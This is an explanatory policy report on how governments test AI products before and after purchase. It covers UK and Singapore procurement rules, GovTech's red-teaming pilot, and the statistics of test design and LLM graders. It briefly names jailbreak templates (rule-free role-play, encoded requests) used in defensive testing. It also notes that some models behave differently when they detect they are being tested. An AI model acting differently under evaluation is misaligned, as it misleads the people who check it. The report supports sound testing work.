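British law allows a department to base a contract award on a trial. In a competitive flexible procedure, the department can shortlist suppliers on their written proposals, have each build a working prototype at its own expense over two to six weeks, and award the contract after seeing the results. The process can take six to ten weeks, compared with 24 or more for a standard paper-based competition. In 2025 the housing ministry and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) began using this process to buy a tool for speeding up planning decisions,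 with two weeks for the prototypes and a "demo day" at the end.

The demo day is a real test only if the ministry chooses the examples, such as thirty planning applications that no bidder has seen, along with the decisions experienced planners made on them. Unpaid prototypes suit companies that can spare engineers for a fortnight, so the ministry may lose some small suppliers before trying their products.

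Most departments will find it easier to buy from a list of suppliers that the government's purchasing agency has already admitted. In May 2026, DSIT told Parliament that the agency's dynamic purchasing system for AI, an open list that suppliers can join at any time, gave access to 598 suppliers (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The agency makes basic compliance checks and leaves the buyer to complete them. A company's place on the list doesn't mean that anyone has tested its product.

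DSIT and the Cabinet Office were meanwhile working on a recommendation from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee for an AI procurement framework. They had planned to implement it by January 2026 but postponed the target date to September, according to Beyond the Vote.

### The AI Security Institute's part

The AI Security Institute has some of the best model testers in any government, but its published remit gives it no regular role in checking products before departments buy them. It tests leading systems before their release, works with developers on safety and informs policymakers. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The government describes the institute's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, and contrasts this with assurance across the whole chain of companies that build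 and use AI.

A purchasing team also can't count on seeing the results. When an MP asked what DSIT knew about the institute's assessment of Grok, xAI's model, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, declined to give a running commentary on the models being tested. Officials may be able to learn more in private, but a local council choosing between two chatbots probably can't. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* concludes that organisations must keep doing their own checks, since whoever deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves.

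The institute does help in two smaller ways. It worked with the government's AI incubator to red-team GOV.UK Chat, though that was an in-house product (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). It has also released Inspect, free software for evaluating language models, which the cross-government testers recommend to departments. Any buyer with a technically able team can use Inspect on a product it is considering, but the team still has to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer.

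DSIT also has cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic is developing an assistant for GOV.UK services, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a March answer by Narayan (2026). The institute works closely with all three companies on research into serious risks. It may therefore learn more about their models than any customer does, but the guidance for buyers doesn't describe how a department could obtain the institute's findings to use in a purchase.

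### Security terms and large purchases

Security requirements for sellers are firmer. In May 2026, an MP asked whether DSIT had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-teaming requirements in public purchases of AI. The reply of 11 June, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites EN 304 223, a standard that Britain helped to create at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI developers and deployers. Departments also put security schedules into their contracts, and these do bind the supplier.

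The minister also mentioned independent red-teaming of the government's critical assets, but cited no rule requiring departments to red-team an AI product before buying it. The government was "considering" how to provide more assurance of specific products, with the amount of checking based on how critical the supplier is. If this happens, it would be closer to testing by buyers than anything in the current guidance.

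Under the UK Government's *PPN 025* (2026), which took effect on 19 June, central bodies should consult a lead department early when they buy in four sectors that matter to national security. For AI, that department is DSIT. The UK Government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) sets the threshold for consultation at £5 million and covers AI hardware, AI in essential national services, and AI that handles sensitive or personal information. DWP's £19.5 million phone contract would probably qualify today, because callers discuss their health and money.

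In this note, the government worries that Britain might lose access to computing power or come to depend on a few foreign companies. It doesn't ask DSIT to check whether a product works. The arrangement could still help with testing, because DSIT is the parent department of the AI Security Institute and should now hear about many of the biggest AI purchases before they begin. DSIT could easily ask the institute which of them deserve a proper trial.

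The same note could make testing less effective in some cases. It encourages departments to use the Procurement Act's national security exemption where they can justify it, which may mean setting aside the usual competition and openness requirements. A department that negotiates with a single supplier can test the product thoroughly but has no rival bid to fall back on.

### Paying someone else to check

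A department without its own testers can hire them. According to the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies operate in Britain's market for AI assurance, meaning services that measure or verify whether an AI system is trustworthy. The market was worth about £1 billion in 2024. DSIT says the quality of these services is unclear. The national accreditation service has not approved any of the organisations that issue the existing certificates in AI assurance, and DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could do harm.

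DSIT considered three ways to raise standards: certifying the individuals who do the work, certifying the procedures they follow, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. In September 2026 a consortium was still working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to *One year on* by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The government has also paid for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, under a contract worth £10.5 million before tax (Find a Tender, 2026). The centre's tasks include research on how to evaluate highly capable systems.

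DSIT left AI product certification out of the roadmap. A small council therefore can't ask for a certified chatbot, and each buyer has to repeat much of the same work. There is a fair case for the omission. DSIT points out that certifying security products under an older international scheme, the Common Criteria, took six months to a year on average, and that its cost put off many firms. A certificate that took that long would often apply to a version of the model that the vendor had already replaced. Like a central test, it also wouldn't cover the council's own documents and instructions.

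Outside testers have the same trouble getting access as buyers do. DSIT reports that companies are often reluctant to show assurance firms their data or models for fear of losing commercial secrets. The consortium is drawing up a list of what a tester needs to see. A purchasing department could secure access earlier than most customers can by making access for its chosen tester a condition of the bid. The 2020 guidelines already come close to this by allowing buyers to require an independent audit.

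The department is responsible for an AI system's outputs, whoever checks it. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by UK Parliament, Narayan agreed that departments remain accountable for discriminatory outputs from AI they deploy, both under legislation and under the duty on public bodies to consider equality. A claimant harmed by a biased tool may have a case against the department even if the fault is in a model the department never saw. This legal risk is a better reason to test than anything in the Playbook, though it is easy to overlook when a contract is running late.

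### The British and American rules side by side

US federal agencies have more formal obligations than British departments, and their sellers can expect more testing terms in the contract. In practice the difference is smaller when a contract is awarded, because an American agency can decide that a trial is impracticable and a British department can choose not to hold one. The difference is larger once a system is in use, because a British board can accept a known fault and keep using the system within the general law, while an American agency would need a waiver to do the same with high-impact AI.

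| | United States, AI purchases in general | United States, high-impact AI | United Kingdom, central government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds agencies, with testing of bids "to the greatest extent practicable" | Binds agencies, subject to written waivers | Advice on testing; security terms bind once they are in a contract |
| Who tests | The agency; the vendor may run later tests under supervision | The agency, or the vendor using the agency's data | The department's own team, with outside auditors optional |
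| Test data | Defined by the agency in independent evaluations, and the vendor should not see it | May go to the vendor where the agency has no direct access | The department's choice; it may share data equally with all bidders |
| Timing | Before the award, then regularly during the contract | Before deployment, then monitoring in use | Before deployment and after changes; a trial before the award is optional |
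| Consequence of failure | None fixed for the award; later remedies depend on the contract | The agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices | A board decides whether to deploy, delay or accept the risk; remedies against the seller depend on the contract |

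## How does Singapore's government test the AI it uses?

Singapore's published rules require agencies to test generative AI applications against targets for accuracy, safety and quality, and a central body reviews public-facing and other sensitive applications before launch. British government testers recommend much the same work but let each department decide how much to do. In both countries the tests tend to come late. Singapore's rules tie testing to launch and contain no instruction to try rival products before signing a contract.

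### Builder, buyer and adviser

GovTech builds AI, buys it and advises other agencies on it. It built Pair, a general-purpose chatbot that about 80% of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used by November 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025). CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reports that in August 2026 GovTech was also trying out a chatbot that gives official information to the public.

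The systems the government builds overlap with those it buys. In a briefing to industry, GovTech (2024) said that companies develop, or help develop, more than 80% of government systems. An application that counts as the government's own may therefore contain a lot of contractors' code, and it often runs on a commercial model.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes guidance for the whole economy, including the national framework for AI governance, which GovTech turns into engineering processes and tools for agencies, according to GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025). The AI Verify Foundation works alongside IMDA and publishes testing tools that anyone can use. IMDA's guidance on testing is voluntary, so a bank can launch a chatbot without following it, but a government agency launching one is subject to GovTech's controls.

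### The requirement applies at launch

The controls belong to IM8, the government's technology rulebook, which GovTech administers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published all of IM8, so there could be stricter rules on tenders in the unpublished part. The published part has three levels of controls, which GovTech's *System Security Plan (SSP)* defines. Level 0 controls are mandatory. Level 1 controls are basic requirements that agencies and their contractors apply according to risk, and Level 2 controls are good practices to consider.

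The tests are at Level 1. GovTech's *Generative AI*, a template for systems that use generative models, requires an agency to decide what counts as accurate for its purpose, set a target, test the application against it and add safeguards to meet it. The agency must do the same for safety and quality. An agency that wants to depart from these controls must submit its proposal to the government's AI Development Group. GovTech sets no pass mark, so a team could in principle choose an easy one.

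A Level 0 control makes this harder to get away with. Before a closed beta (a trial with a limited group of users), the agency must approve the application's security plan, which shows how the team has dealt with the risks. If the application faces the public, acts as an agent, or involves the national interest or critical infrastructure, the agency must also declare it to the AI Development Group before the beta and complete the group's review before launch. The agency only has to declare other applications when they launch. Assistants that officers make within the approved limits of certain platforms need neither step, because GovTech treats making them as using AI, not developing it.

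American rules for an AI system depend on how much its output affects a decision about somebody, while Singapore's review depends mainly on who uses the system and what it can do. A public chatbot that explains rent assistance would need a central review in Singapore but might not have to meet the American minimum practices. An internal tool that ranks applications for rent assistance could count as high-impact under the American rules, but in Singapore it might only need to be declared, unless officials judged that it affected the national interest.

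The rules' coverage of vendors' products is less clear. The fuller catalogue of controls, also titled *Generative AI*, has a separate control for AI software that a company runs as a service. That control covers where the provider hosts the service and how long it keeps data, but does not mention the quality of the answers. However, the control on safety tests recommends using a product's own defences against malicious instructions where they exist, and gives Microsoft's Copilot as an example, so GovTech evidently expected it to apply to at least some bought products. The control does not specify who must run the tests, so an agency could apparently rely on the vendor's. In a parliamentary answer in May, MDDI (2026) said that AI tools go through safety and accuracy testing before officers receive them, and did not distinguish between tools the government builds and tools it buys.

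There is less evidence on tenders. In 2022, GovTech said it would progressively add technical assessments to the evaluation of technology tenders (*Government's FY22 ICT spending to hold steady, close to $4 billion*). The plan predated ChatGPT and covered technology in general. In August 2026, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that agencies assess their AI within government-wide requirements for procurement, governance and security, but it did not describe the procurement requirements. Agencies may well test AI products while comparing bids, but the published controls do not require it.

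| Point in the process | What the published rules ask | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Technical assessments for technology tenders in general, phased in from 2022 | Not specific to AI |
| Closed beta | Agency approves the security plan; sensitive uses declared centrally | Mandatory |
| Testing | Accuracy, safety and quality measured against the agency's own targets | Required, but an agency can propose a departure |
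| Launch of a public-facing, agentic or critical application | Review by the AI Development Group | Mandatory |
| Launch of other applications | Declaration to the same group | Mandatory |
| After an update | Repeat the tests | Recommended |

One data rule also helps testers. For data classified as restricted or above, the provider must agree to delete inputs and outputs within 24 hours and not to train on them. If an agency gives its test questions that classification, the vendor can't lawfully save them to tune the next version.

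### One chatbot, from risks to retest

GovTech's engineers drew on their own pilot to set out a testing procedure that an agency could use when preparing, for example, a chatbot to answer the public's questions about rent assistance. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) argue that most safety tests examine a model alone, although an application's instructions, documents and filters can change how safely it behaves.

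The team starts by choosing which risks to test for. GovTech's list has three groups: undesirable content, such as hate speech and encouragement of self-harm; specialised advice on law, money or medicine; and political content. Specialised advice matters more for a government than for most companies, since people may trust a state chatbot's advice more than they should. Testing for political content protects the civil service's neutrality. A team drops the tests that don't suit its application, such as the medical tests for a biology tutor that has to answer medical questions. The rent chatbot must talk about household finances without recommending investments, so its team would have to rewrite the financial tests before using them.

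Testers next prepare the prompts, each of which should target one risk in words a resident might use. GovTech includes Singlish, the local form of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, and bases its definition of hateful content partly on Singapore's workplace discrimination law. One prompt reads "any kpod supplier in sg to recommend?" (a kpod is a drug-laced vape). A model trained mostly on Western text may not recognise the slang, and an American benchmark is unlikely to include it. Testers then make the prompts harder, for instance by telling the chatbot to play a character with no rules or by encoding the request so that a simple filter cannot read it.

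The team sends every prompt to the finished application through a single interface and records the replies. The safety score is the share of replies that are safe, and for many risks a refusal counts as safe. A program can detect refusals by looking for phrases like "I cannot", but it will miss a chatbot that declines by pointing the user to a helpline. A second language model can judge the replies more flexibly but needs more computing power. Goh and colleagues advise comparing this model's judgments with those of human markers, because its mistakes affect the score. They offer no general pass mark and recommend that people read the failures before deciding whether they are tolerable.

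If the chatbot does badly, the team can add filters. GovTech's internal service, Sentinel, screens what users type and what the application replies for toxic language, attempts to override instructions, personal data and invented claims. One of its filters, LionGuard, has a version trained on Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. Teams can adjust how strict the filters are. A strict violence filter might block more abuse, but it might also block a tenant who asks for help after leaving a violent partner. The retest should therefore include ordinary questions as well as attacks.

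Litmus, GovTech's testing service, makes retesting easier because teams can connect it to their software release system, so that the tests run again when the code changes. GovTech's controls recommend retesting after any change to the model, instructions or connected tools. Litmus seems to be optional. GovTech's product page, *Litmus*, still labelled it a proof of concept in May 2025, and that November GovTech was advising agencies to use it before launch. GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, which explains output testing and filters to government developers, is also guidance.

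### What the pilot found

Goh and colleagues tried the procedure on two chatbots that were about to open to the public. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones. A language model judged whether the chatbots refused. This method worked better than the others the researchers considered, and the same judge could score both chatbots even though they replied in noticeably different ways.

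According to Goh and colleagues, the tests exposed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release, and officials became more confident in the chatbots. But Goh and colleagues do not name the underlying models or publish failure rates from before or after the fixes, so readers can't tell whether 1% or 30% of the attacks succeeded. The pilot is decent evidence that a government team can run tests on this scale and find things to fix, but weak evidence that the chatbots ended up safe. The officials' confidence means little without the failure rates, and the people who designed the method also reported on it.

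The method also has gaps that matter to a benefits office. Goh and colleagues had not yet extended it to multi-turn conversations, so it could miss unsafe answers that a user gets only by pressing the chatbot over ten messages. They also point out that the safety score does not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score. One that gave every user the wrong income limit could also score well, and only the separate accuracy test would catch the error.

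GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* applies a similar idea to choosing a model. It gives models locally written harmful prompts in four roles (general chatbot, career adviser, physics tutor and writer of job descriptions) and measures the share they refuse. An agency could use results like these to narrow its options before building or buying anything, though it would still have to test the finished application.

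### Lessons from the Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which extended beyond government. It paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that had real generative AI applications, in ten industries including finance, healthcare and the public sector, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its 'starter kit' for generative AI apps*. The pilot's main finding was that risks depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, which makes it hard to choose a manageable set of tests. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life.

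A hospital and a housing office, for example, could buy chatbots that run on the same model and need almost entirely different tests. Earlier experiments that Goh and colleagues cite support this point, because harmless-looking extra training, a connection to a document library and small edits to the instructions each made models less safe. The advice on experts is also useful before a purchase, since caseworkers know which wrong answers cost people money and can put those cases into the tender's requirements. An outside tester who arrives after the award may never hear about them.

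The pairing also suggests that agencies without their own testers can use outside ones. But the organisations in the pilot had volunteered and given the testers access, and a vendor may be reluctant to do the same.

IMDA used the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write a Starter Kit for testing applications, with help from GovTech. IMDA (2026) issued the kit in January as voluntary guidelines. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. In October IMDA added a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Britain considered accrediting firms but judged its market too immature. If Singapore's scheme works, a small agency will at least have a list of testers to start from.

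The agent guide fills a gap in the earlier methods, which mostly score text and so can miss an agent's mistaken actions, such as deleting the wrong file. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the new toolkit checks which tools an agent used, what data it reached and what it decided. GovTech already asks agencies, in its own controls, to test an application's actions as well as its output.

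### What in-house engineers can and cannot do

The clearest gain for a small state is that its engineers can fix some faults without the vendor. If a commercial model handles Singlish abuse badly, GovTech can put a filter in front of it in its own application. Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that GovTech's PlatformAI service gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel already built in. GovTech also plans to keep its security controls, including limits on deleting files or emailing outsiders, in place when agencies add or replace outside AI tools, according to Malay Mail (2026). An agency can then change suppliers without rebuilding its safeguards from scratch.

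Sharing saves work too, since a Singaporean agency can start with GovTech's list of risks and its prompts. GovTech has also obtained the data-retention commitments centrally for selected models, so agencies using those models don't have to negotiate their own. But a provider may be more willing to make commitments about data than to change how a model behaves.

Much less of this works for a finished product that a vendor runs itself. An agency can add Sentinel only to an application that it or its contractor can change. With a closed product, it has to use the vendor's filters, ask for a fix or stop using the product. Some agencies may also lack the skill to use the central tools. In its August answer, MDDI said the depth and maturity of AI adoption remained uneven across agencies.

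GovTech's engineers can stop a bad reply from reaching a resident, but they can't remove the tendency that produced it from a commercial model. Goh and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms over more abstract ones such as existential risk. This is sensible for a public chatbot, but a good score is then no evidence about other risks, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks. Goh and colleagues also warn that testing applications could shift the burden away from the leading developers, and say it should complement the developers' own safety evaluations rather than replace them.

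### Would it work in other small states?

Other buyers could probably use the testing method, because it needs only black-box access. Goh and colleagues list Britain's Inspect and the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot among the open-source tools that work this way. They recommend starting with a small set of prompts and adding to it. If writing and checking a prompt took five minutes, one person could produce a set as large as GovTech's basic one, which has 1,600 prompts, in less than four weeks.

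Other governments also have reason to write their own tests. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviews 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and finds none that meets all its criteria for public-sector use. The Dutch have started with ordinary language models, and *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 of them on quality, bias and efficiency for government work in Dutch, presenting the results for non-specialists. Singapore has also been promoting its experience abroad, including through an AI Playbook for Small States that it wrote with Rwanda, listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

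The argument against copying Singapore's approach is that it depends on money, staff and authority that other governments may lack. Singapore's government expected to spend nearly S$4 billion on technology in 2022. GovTech can spread the cost of a testing service over more than 2,000 government systems and use engineers who already run shared platforms for them. It also both advises agencies and administers the rules they must follow. A five-person digital office in a poorer country could copy the prompts but still lack the authority to delay another ministry's launch. The Dutch example doesn't answer this objection, because the Netherlands is a rich country of about 18 million people and its benchmark compares models, not finished applications.

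Language may be an even bigger obstacle. Singapore's government works mainly in English, which commercial models and automated judges tend to handle best. Even so, LionGuard 2 only partly covers Tamil, one of the country's four official languages. Where most claimants write in a language with little text online, the model, the filter and the judge may all handle it poorly, and officials would have to mark far more of the answers by hand.

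Other governments should be able to copy Singapore's tests fairly easily, but its central review and ability to make repairs will be much harder to copy. A small state with two capable engineers could probably test its most important chatbot before launch. If the chatbot failed, the engineers would probably have to rely on the vendor to fix it.

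## How is a pre-purchase test designed, and what can its numbers show?

A buyer's test works like an opinion poll. An agency cannot test a product on every question the public will ask, so it asks a few hundred, marks the answers and estimates how the product would do on the rest. Asking more questions reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to a biased choice of questions or careless marking.

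Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between two chatbots, A and B, and expects the winner to answer a million questions a year. The products and their scores are imaginary, but the arithmetic would be the same for real ones. The agency could start from recent guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026 and invited comments from procurement specialists, among others. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026). Both guides focus on automated benchmarks, and the network's doesn't cover how to write a new test, so the agency would have to adapt them.

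### What counts as a failure

The agency should write down which answers count as failures before anyone sees the products' answers. "The chatbot must be accurate" is too vague to mark consistently. Suppose a claimant asks whether a part-time job will end her housing benefit, and the chatbot gives the right income limit but doesn't mention that she must report the job. One caseworker might pass that answer and another might fail it. A more usable standard is that an answer fails if a claimant who followed it would lose money, miss a deadline or break a rule. Refusing a question that the agency's leaflets answer should also count as a failure.

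Some failures should be counted separately from overall accuracy, because a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may still tell a few eligible people that they have no claim, or reveal one claimant's details to another. The International Network advises testers to match the statistic to the purpose, using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case measures to assess risk.

Two caseworkers can then try out the rules on fifty old answers from the phone service. Wherever they disagree, the agency probably needs to rewrite the rule.

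### Questions the vendors have not seen

The best questions come from last year's anonymised calls and letters, with the topics in their real proportions. The caseworkers who write the correct answers should note which rule each answer is based on. If the agency also wants to know how well the chatbots handle Spanish, it may need a separate sample. If only a tenth of a 600-question test is in Spanish, a 90% score on those 60 questions has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way.

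Test questions can leak in several ways. Questions posted on a public website can end up in the training data of the model behind a chatbot. A vendor can store what the agency types during a trial and use it to tune the next version. A chatbot that searches the web may find the answers there. If a fifth of the questions leaked and Chatbot A got all of those right, its score would rise from 90% to 92%, which could decide a close competition.

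For this reason, M-25-22 says vendors should not have access to the data used in independent evaluations. If the agency gives both vendors practice questions, it should keep those out of the final test. The International Network counts adjusting a system on the same data that produces its final score among the most common and consequential mistakes. A few questions about this year's new benefit rates are also a useful check. If a product does much worse on them than on older questions, its vendor may have seen the older ones, though the new ones could just be harder.

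NIST is working on the leakage problem centrally through its AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), an organisation can submit a dataset that nobody else has, along with a task, and receive measurements of leading models. Developers submit models and learn how their models compare with others, but the data stay in a closed environment where no one can train on them. NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

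The programme opened with three tests and the results of a single model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. So far it has little to offer a benefits agency. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar scores on new data or tasks, and not to treat a result as an endorsement. An agency could offer its own questions, but NIST will accept only a very limited number of new tests in the current phase, and the results would describe models, not finished applications.

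The agency's own trial is harder to keep confidential, because the test questions have to pass through the vendor's servers. The agency needs a written promise that the vendor will delete them, like the one Singapore requires for restricted data.

### The same questions, put to a fixed version

Each vendor should supply the version it intends to deliver and not change it until the test is over. The agency records the versions of the product and the underlying model, the standing instructions, the filters, the document library and the company that hosts the model. The International Network warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts, for instance because one host has compressed the model's weights to save money.

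The two chatbots should get identical questions, but each vendor can choose the settings that suit its own chatbot, because the agency is buying finished products. Both chatbots' answers have to be marked the same way. Staff can remove the product names and shuffle the answers so that caseworkers don't know which chatbot wrote each one.

A short trial run will usually expose practical faults, such as answers that the recording software cuts off. For the full run, the agency should word its questions as claimants would and send them through ordinary accounts, because some models behave differently when cues suggest they are being tested. It should also keep every question and answer, since a total score alone can't show why a product failed.

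Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Asking each question three times will show how consistent a product is, but asking 600 questions three times is not the same as asking 1,800 separate questions, because a product that applies a rule incorrectly will tend to do so every time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an old model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. Readers therefore cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what a customer needs to know.

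### How many questions are enough

For a single product, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. If the agency expects about 90% accuracy and wants to be within three points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385.

If a buyer repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, or about 1,540 instead of 385. With only 100 questions, the margin is nearly six percentage points.

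Small tests also need more careful statistics. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a common way to calculate such ranges, the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws samples from the test's own results. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran extensive simulations and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

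Comparing two products takes more questions than measuring one. Suppose Chatbot A is really right 90% of the time and Chatbot B 93%. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power") and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. If it gives each chatbot its own separate sample, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.03² ≈ 1,350.

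Caseworkers would have to write 2,700 questions.

Giving both products the same questions is much cheaper. Some questions are easy for any chatbot and some are hard for all of them, and neither kind helps the agency choose. It learns from the questions that one product gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that happens on 7% of questions, with B alone right on 5% and A alone right on 2%. The formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, then gives

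n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600.

A slightly fuller formula gives about 610. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as this method.

The saving depends on how much the products' mistakes overlap. If A and B made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on nearly 16% of questions, and the agency would need about 1,350 questions again. It can roughly estimate the overlap from a pilot. It should also check its software, because three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala tried make it easy to halve the required number by accident. Here, that error would mean stopping at about 300 questions.

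Leaderboards cannot replace pre-purchase testing. Kotawala found that one widely used benchmark of about 12,000 questions could not reliably tell apart four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in its top ten.

### A pass mark set in advance

An official who already prefers Chatbot A could see its score and then decide that 89% is good enough. To prevent this, the agency can set the pass mark and the marking rules before the test and publish them in the solicitation. Researchers call this preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice.

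A pass mark equal to the accuracy an agency needs may be too lenient. If the agency needs at least 90% accuracy and passes any product that scores 90%, a product with a true accuracy of exactly 90% will pass about half the time, and a slightly worse one will often pass too. With 610 questions, the agency could instead require 562 correct answers, or 92.1%. A product with a true accuracy of 90% would then pass about one time in twenty, but the agency would wrongly reject a product with a true accuracy of 93% about one time in five. It can reduce both risks only by asking more questions.

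The agency now runs its test and gets these results.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 537 | 12 | 549 |
| A wrong | 30 | 31 | 61 |
| Total | 567 | 43 | 610 |

Chatbot B passes with 567 and Chatbot A fails with 549. B leads by 18 questions, or about three points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 5.0 points. An analyst who forgot that both products answered the same questions would calculate a range of −0.2 to 6.1 points and conclude that B's lead could be due to chance.

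B is very likely more accurate, but the agency still has to decide whether three points are worth paying for. According to the healthcare primer, a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. Here, three points would mean about 30,000 fewer wrong answers a year, which probably justifies a somewhat higher price.

### Failures too rare for the test to find

A test of a few hundred questions can measure the rate of ordinary mistakes fairly well, but it provides little information about rare, serious ones. Suppose the agency puts 300 questions to Chatbot B and it never reveals another claimant's details. A chatbot that revealed such details in one of every 1,000 answers, on average, would still reveal none in 300 answers about 74% of the time.

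The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For 300 trials that limit is 1%, so the agency cannot rule out 10,000 disclosures in a million answers. The true number may well be far lower, but the agency can't tell from this test.

Kaur calculates how many trials without a failure it takes to rule out a given failure rate at this standard. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials, 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.01% takes 29,956. At two minutes an answer, a caseworker would need about 1,000 hours to mark the largest test. Even if no answer failed, the agency would still have to allow for up to 100 disclosures a year.

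These figures assume that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. A tester under pressure may write 30 questions and reword each one ten times. Even if the answers within each group are only weakly correlated (0.1), the 300 questions carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

An agency could reasonably respond by relying less on the test. A chatbot with no access to claimants' records can't reveal them, and the agency can confirm the lack of access by checking how the system is built. For errors that the agency can't prevent through design, live use will provide far more trials than any pre-purchase test, provided someone checks samples of the answers.

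### When a model marks the answers

Marking 30,000 answers by hand is so slow that testers increasingly have another language model do it. This automated grader also makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Suppose it flags 80% of bad answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 answers with a true failure rate of 5%, 500 are bad and the grader flags 400 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 good answers. The apparent failure rate is 875 in 10,000, or 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged answers are good.

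If the agency knows the grader's error rates, it can reverse the distortion. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for failure rates:

true failure rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, so here the result is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05. The error rates in this example are invented but plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had about 87% sensitivity and 97% specificity when judging whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and applies the same correction.

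Without the correction, the agency could reject the right product, because Chatbot B's true accuracy of 93% would appear as 89.75%, below even the lenient pass mark. This grader overstates failure rates below 20% and understates those above 20%.

Grading errors may also affect the two products differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that both fail half the time. A grader with 80% overall accuracy on each could still report failure rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's answers. In the benefits test, suppose Chatbot B writes longer replies and the grader wrongly flags 8% of its good answers, compared with 5% of A's. B would then appear to fail 13.0% of the time and A 12.5%, although B is the better product. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)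 notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. The agency should therefore measure the grader's error rates separately for each chatbot.

To do that, caseworkers have to mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked, and the size of this sample limits how precise the correction can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty from both the test and this sample. If the grader marks all 610 answers and the agency has estimated the grader's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad answers, the corrected failure rate of 5% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. If caseworkers marked all 610 answers themselves, the margin would be under two points. To match that with this grader, they would have to check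 about 1,000 good answers, even if the grader could mark an unlimited number. For a test of this size, the agency should have caseworkers mark every answer.

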